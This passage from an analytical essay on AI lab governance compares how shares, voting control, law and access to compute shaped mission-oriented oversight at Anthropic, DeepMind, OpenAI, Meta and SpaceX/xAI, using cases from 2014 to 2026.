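The government intervened again in June because it thought Anthropic's safeguards were too weak. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said officials gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw Fable 5 and a more capable model, Mythos 5. At about 5.30 p.m. on 12 June, the White House sent a letter placing both models under export controls. The controls barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including people living in the United States and many of Anthropic's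 staff. Anthropic couldn't reliably separate American users from foreign ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

The letter relied partly on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). White House adviser David Sacks said officials had acted "reluctantly" after Amodei refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, Reuters reports. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 with extra cybersecurity safeguards, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

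The government acted far faster than a supplier could under a contract that requires 30 days' notice. It didn't need to cut off any machines, because Anthropic obeyed the letter. But no neutral body examined the evidence first, and the government didn't publish the order at the time. Sastry and colleagues recommend procedural safeguards for controls on compute, and the same reasoning applies to direct controls on models.

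A board can't count on the government to enforce its lab's mission. In February, officials punished Anthropic for restricting its models too much, and in June they restricted two of its models because they thought the safeguards were too weak.

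## Do shares, votes and law explain the record better than compute?

Shares, votes and law explain better than compute does whether a lab has an independent board or trust that can overrule the company's owners for the sake of a mission. Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceX's AI division all rely mainly on data centres that their own company owns, yet none has such a body. Compute matters more once one exists and staff want to leave to continue work it opposes. The firing of Sam Altman in 2023 is the only clear case of this.

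### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. According to Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis didn't need to sell. DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to fund its research by designing games. He hoped to gain Google's money and computing power without losing control.

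The founders negotiated some protection before the sale. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. The agreement gave an Ethics Board control over the core technology of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. All three founders reportedly sat on this board, but the companies never named its members.

The agreement didn't protect DeepMind's other work. In November 2018 Google took over DeepMind Health, which made software for hospitals, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals only three days' notice. The health team had a review panel of outside experts, but one of them, Mike Bracken, had already quit over concerns that the panel was just for show. The panel's head disagreed and said its members could criticise DeepMind openly.

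DeepMind's leaders also spent years seeking a legal separation from Google. In *The Race for AI Supremacy* (Hendrix, 2024), Parmy Olson, the journalist who broke the story, says the plan was for DeepMind to become a "global interest corporation", something like a charity or a United Nations agency, under an ethics board of prominent outsiders. The founders approached people such as Barack Obama and Al Gore, and some of those they approached agreed to serve.

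Google ended the talks in late April 2021, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind* (Singh, 2021), which summarises Olson's Wall Street Journal report. Google rejected both a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those nonprofits use. Instead, an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

### Did Google's compute decide the outcome?

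Google's shares in DeepMind are enough to explain its refusal. It owned the whole company, so DeepMind couldn't change its legal structure without Google's consent. If DeepMind had built its own data centres after 2014, Google would have owned those too.

Compute and money help explain why the founders accepted the refusal. In 2017 DeepMind billed other Alphabet companies £54 million and lost £282 million, according to Hodson. Its costs were therefore about £336 million, of which its billings covered

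54 ÷ 336 ≈ 16 per cent

An independent DeepMind would have needed somebody else to pay the rest and provide the machines.

DeepMind's founders might have found a company willing to back a lab under a nonprofit's control, since Microsoft had agreed in 2019 to invest in OpenAI and supply its compute. Hodson thought that the staff's loyalty gave Hassabis considerable power over Google, which wouldn't want them to join Facebook or Apple. But if they had left, Google would have kept the machines and most of what they had built. Alphabet had also reportedly made the founders wait two more years before they could leave with all their money from the sale. Hassabis's shares were probably worth about £100 million.

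No public evidence shows that Hassabis threatened to leave or that Google threatened to withhold compute. In November 2023, Microsoft's offer of compute weakened OpenAI's mission body because the people who might leave opposed the board. If compute mattered at DeepMind, it had the opposite effect, because the people who might leave wanted a mission body and an offer of compute from another company would have helped them get one.

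### A lab with plenty of compute and little independence

Google has since given DeepMind a great deal of compute. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes Google as a parent company "that prints cash", a kind of parent OpenAI and Anthropic don't have. But in August 2026, Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chairman. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and reports directly to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

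*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three engineers who said the change reduced DeepMind's independence. Google disputed this and said the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026) quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that DeepMind's mission "does not change". One engineer told Nolan that Google generally responds to poor results by reorganising teams and moving compute between them. Google can therefore change what DeepMind works on without altering its legal structure.

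Google's military work is a clearer test of its commitments. In February 2025 it dropped a public promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher, resigned in June over the deal. Some of DeepMind's London staff tried to form a union, but Google declined to recognise it voluntarily.

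DeepMind's researchers had plenty of other places to work. Fortune's *Google DeepMind losing talent to rival AI labs startups new data show* (2026) reports that Meta and Microsoft were offering them large sums and valuable shares attracted others to OpenAI and Anthropic. But the DeepMind signatories were well under 1 per cent of Google's workforce, whereas more than nine in ten of OpenAI's staff signed their letter in 2023. Access to compute gives employees little power over a company that can easily replace the few who would leave.

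Google owned more compute than any other company when it accepted the Pentagon's terms, while Anthropic rented nearly all of its compute when it refused similar ones. A secure supply of compute may make it easier to resist outside pressure, but it doesn't give managers a reason to resist.

### One person's votes at Meta and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta through shares that carry ten votes each, while ordinary investors get one vote per share. If one person holds all the ten-vote shares, and these make up a fraction x of the company, that person has a majority when

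10x > 1 − x

which is true once x exceeds one-eleventh, or about 9 per cent. In 2025 Zuckerberg had about 61 per cent of the votes with less than 15 per cent of the shares. He can therefore decide who sits on the board, and no director can count on surviving a serious dispute with him.

Zuckerberg could still limit his own power, for example by giving a trust a special class of shares that elects some directors, as Anthropic did, but nobody else at Meta can make him do so. Meta's Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear appeals about posts on its platforms, is a limited precedent. Meta has promised to follow the board's rulings on individual posts, but it treats the board's policy advice as optional. The board has no power over how Meta trains its AI models.

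Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, merged with his rocket company, SpaceX, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit as jury unanimously rules his claims were filed*. Regulatory filings from before the merger show that Musk held about 42 per cent of SpaceX's shares and 79 per cent of its votes. xAI started in 2023 as a Nevada public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in August 2025 that it had dropped that status by May 2024. The company gave up its mission constraint after little more than a year, without a public fight.

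Plentiful compute couldn't have preserved that constraint, because no independent body existed to defend it. Scarce compute might still discourage Meta's or SpaceX's researchers from leaving, but that would strengthen Zuckerberg and Musk.

Fan and Nguyen propose changing company law to require every AI start-up's board to have a safety committee. This would help most at companies where investors and managers share power. Where one person elects the directors, that person would also indirectly choose the committee, unless the law reserved some seats for outsiders.

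### How state officials kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which its nonprofit would give up control of the commercial company. It abandoned that part of the plan in May 2025, after what it described as constructive dialogue with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. They supervise charities in those states, where OpenAI is headquartered and incorporated respectively, and they could have asked a court to block the change. A long delay would have been expensive because SoftBank could reduce its planned investment if OpenAI didn't finish restructuring by the end of 2025.

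The attorneys general therefore had something OpenAI needed, much as a compute supplier does. They allowed the restructuring that October, with conditions. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) explain in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the OpenAI Foundation holds a special Class N share. It gives the foundation almost complete control over who sits on the company's board, and sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a term the company's articles don't define. Anthropic also has Class N shares, but those carry almost no votes.

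The foundation would keep these powers even if it sold its 26 per cent stake. Microsoft owned slightly more of the company and supplied much of its compute, but didn't get them. Law therefore explains who controls OpenAI's board better than equity or compute does. But legal authority doesn't guarantee that the staff would obey the board, since the nonprofit also had clear legal authority when it fired Altman.

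### Who can go to court?

Very few people can sue to enforce a nonprofit's purpose. California law lets the nonprofit, its directors and officers, the attorney general, and anyone the attorney general authorises sue. People with a contractual or property interest in the nonprofit's assets can also sue, but most donors don't have such an interest. Employees and members of the public generally can't sue, even if the nonprofit exists to help them.

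Going public makes it much easier for shareholders to sue over a public benefit corporation's purpose. Shareholders in a private company worth $1 trillion would need to hold $20 billion in shares to sue, but if the company were listed, they would need only $2 million. A charity could buy that many Anthropic shares and bring a case, though it would probably lose because the statute gives directors strong protection.

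Anthropic said in 2023 that it could enforce its trust agreement, and so could groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough. An investor who wants faster growth could meet those requirements as easily as one who cares about safety.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI tested how far a private person can use the courts to enforce a lab's governance. Musk had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years and accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of turning a charity into a business. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a nine-person advisory jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims.

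The time limits were three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *The judge jury never actually ruled on the merits*. Musk filed the case in August 2024, so his trust claim was too late if he knew, or should have known, about the harm before August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

The jury answered only the questions about timing, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), so it never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk said he would appeal, but the judge thought there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026).

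Short time limits for lawsuits work badly when changes are gradual, because a plaintiff who sues early may have little harm to show, and waiting for clear harm may mean missing the deadline. California's attorney general is a more realistic enforcer because the office has ten years to bring a charitable-trust case. It is already investigating OpenAI, as Aguilar and Bracy learned through a public records request. But attorneys general are politicians with many other duties, and they learn about most problems after the fact. They are better placed to stop a restructuring, which takes months and requires legal documents, than a training run.

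### The same people on two boards

OpenAI's nonprofit foundation can supervise the company only if the foundation's directors are willing to act against the company. Nine of the 11 also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, which critics of the company published about a year after the restructuring. The other two, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, do not. California had required the foundation to add one such director within a year, and the foundation appointed Christiano about six weeks before the deadline.

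If the foundation considered replacing the company's directors, nine of the 11 people voting would be deciding whether to remove themselves or their colleagues. The other two, Kolter and Christiano, couldn't outvote them. Directors who sit on both boards do know more about the business and can act faster, and they have the same legal duty to the charity as Kolter and Christiano. But a director who has just approved a product launch at the company is poorly placed to judge it again for the nonprofit.

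Some of the people in charge of OpenAI also have money in its suppliers. *OpenAI Report Card* points to a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a maker of AI chips, made about two months after OpenAI's agreement with California. Altman, Brockman and Adam D'Angelo, a director, all held personal stakes in Cerebras. Slowing OpenAI's work and buying fewer chips could therefore reduce their wealth. In this case, their equity and OpenAI's need for compute would both discourage a slowdown, even though Cerebras had made no demand.

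### Comparing the cases

The table puts these cases beside the disputes and decisions described earlier.

| Case | Who controlled the compute? | Could leavers get it? | Did the mission body prevail? | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's bid for autonomy, ended 2021 | Google | Possibly, from another cloud company | No | Google owned all the shares |
| OpenAI fires Altman, 2023 | Microsoft | Yes, Microsoft offered it | No | Loyalty, employees' shares and the board's silence |
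| OpenAI promises compute to its safety team, 2023–24 | OpenAI's managers, within the lab | Yes, at a rival lab | No, but this was a team and not a board | The promise was vague |
| OpenAI's nonprofit keeps control, 2025 | Mainly Microsoft | Not tested | Yes, on paper | The attorneys general |
| OpenAI's board loses most of its AGI clause, 2025–26 | Microsoft, then several suppliers | Not tested | No | OpenAI needed investors' money |
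| Anthropic keeps its limits on military use, 2026 | Mainly Amazon and Google | Not tested | The limits survived | The chief executive supported them |
| Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | Google | Yes, at rival labs | No independent body; the protesters lost | Google's managers had full authority |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delays training, 2026 | Several suppliers | Not tested | No known conflict | Managers wanted the delays |
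| Meta and SpaceX | The company itself | Yes, at rival labs | No independent body | The founder's votes |

A mission body can fail even if no supplier is offering compute to people who leave. OpenAI's board gave up most of the AGI clause without a walkout, and Google could refuse DeepMind's plan simply because it owned the company.

It is harder to say whether an offer to continue the same work elsewhere is enough to defeat a board. A board with clear legal authority has faced staff with such an option only once, in November 2023. The board lost, but it had also explained itself badly and dismissed a popular chief executive. If boards lost half of all such disputes for reasons unrelated to compute, there would be a 50% chance of seeing a defeat in a single case.

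A board doesn't need to own compute to keep its legal powers, as OpenAI's nonprofit showed in 2025. It might still need control over compute to make unwilling managers follow an order. No case in the table tests this, because no mission body has owned its lab's machines. The cases where a mission constraint survived in 2026 don't test it either, because the managers agreed with the constraint.

Several cases fit more than one explanation. Google both owned DeepMind and supplied its compute, and Microsoft was both an investor in OpenAI and its cloud provider, so it is hard to tell whether any influence they had came from shares or compute. SpaceX is a better test of compute because it has no known shares in Anthropic, but nobody has shown that it tried to change any of Anthropic's safety decisions.

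The cases are also few and connected. Four of the nine rows concern OpenAI alone. Three of the directors who had fired Altman lost their seats after the board's defeat in 2023, so different people negotiated with Microsoft and the attorneys general in 2025.

Publicity may distort the picture too. Suppose boards win 70 out of 100 disputes with their managers, but outsiders hear about only 5 per cent of the wins and 30 per cent of the losses. They would then know of 3.5 wins and 9 losses on average, and would conclude that boards lose

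9 ÷ (3.5 + 9) = 72 per cent

of the time, when the true figure is 30 per cent. Losses may well attract more attention, since a defeated director has a reason to talk to journalists and a chief executive who quietly drops a plan does not. But the bias could also run the other way, since a board that gives in before it proposes a rule leaves no public dispute to count.
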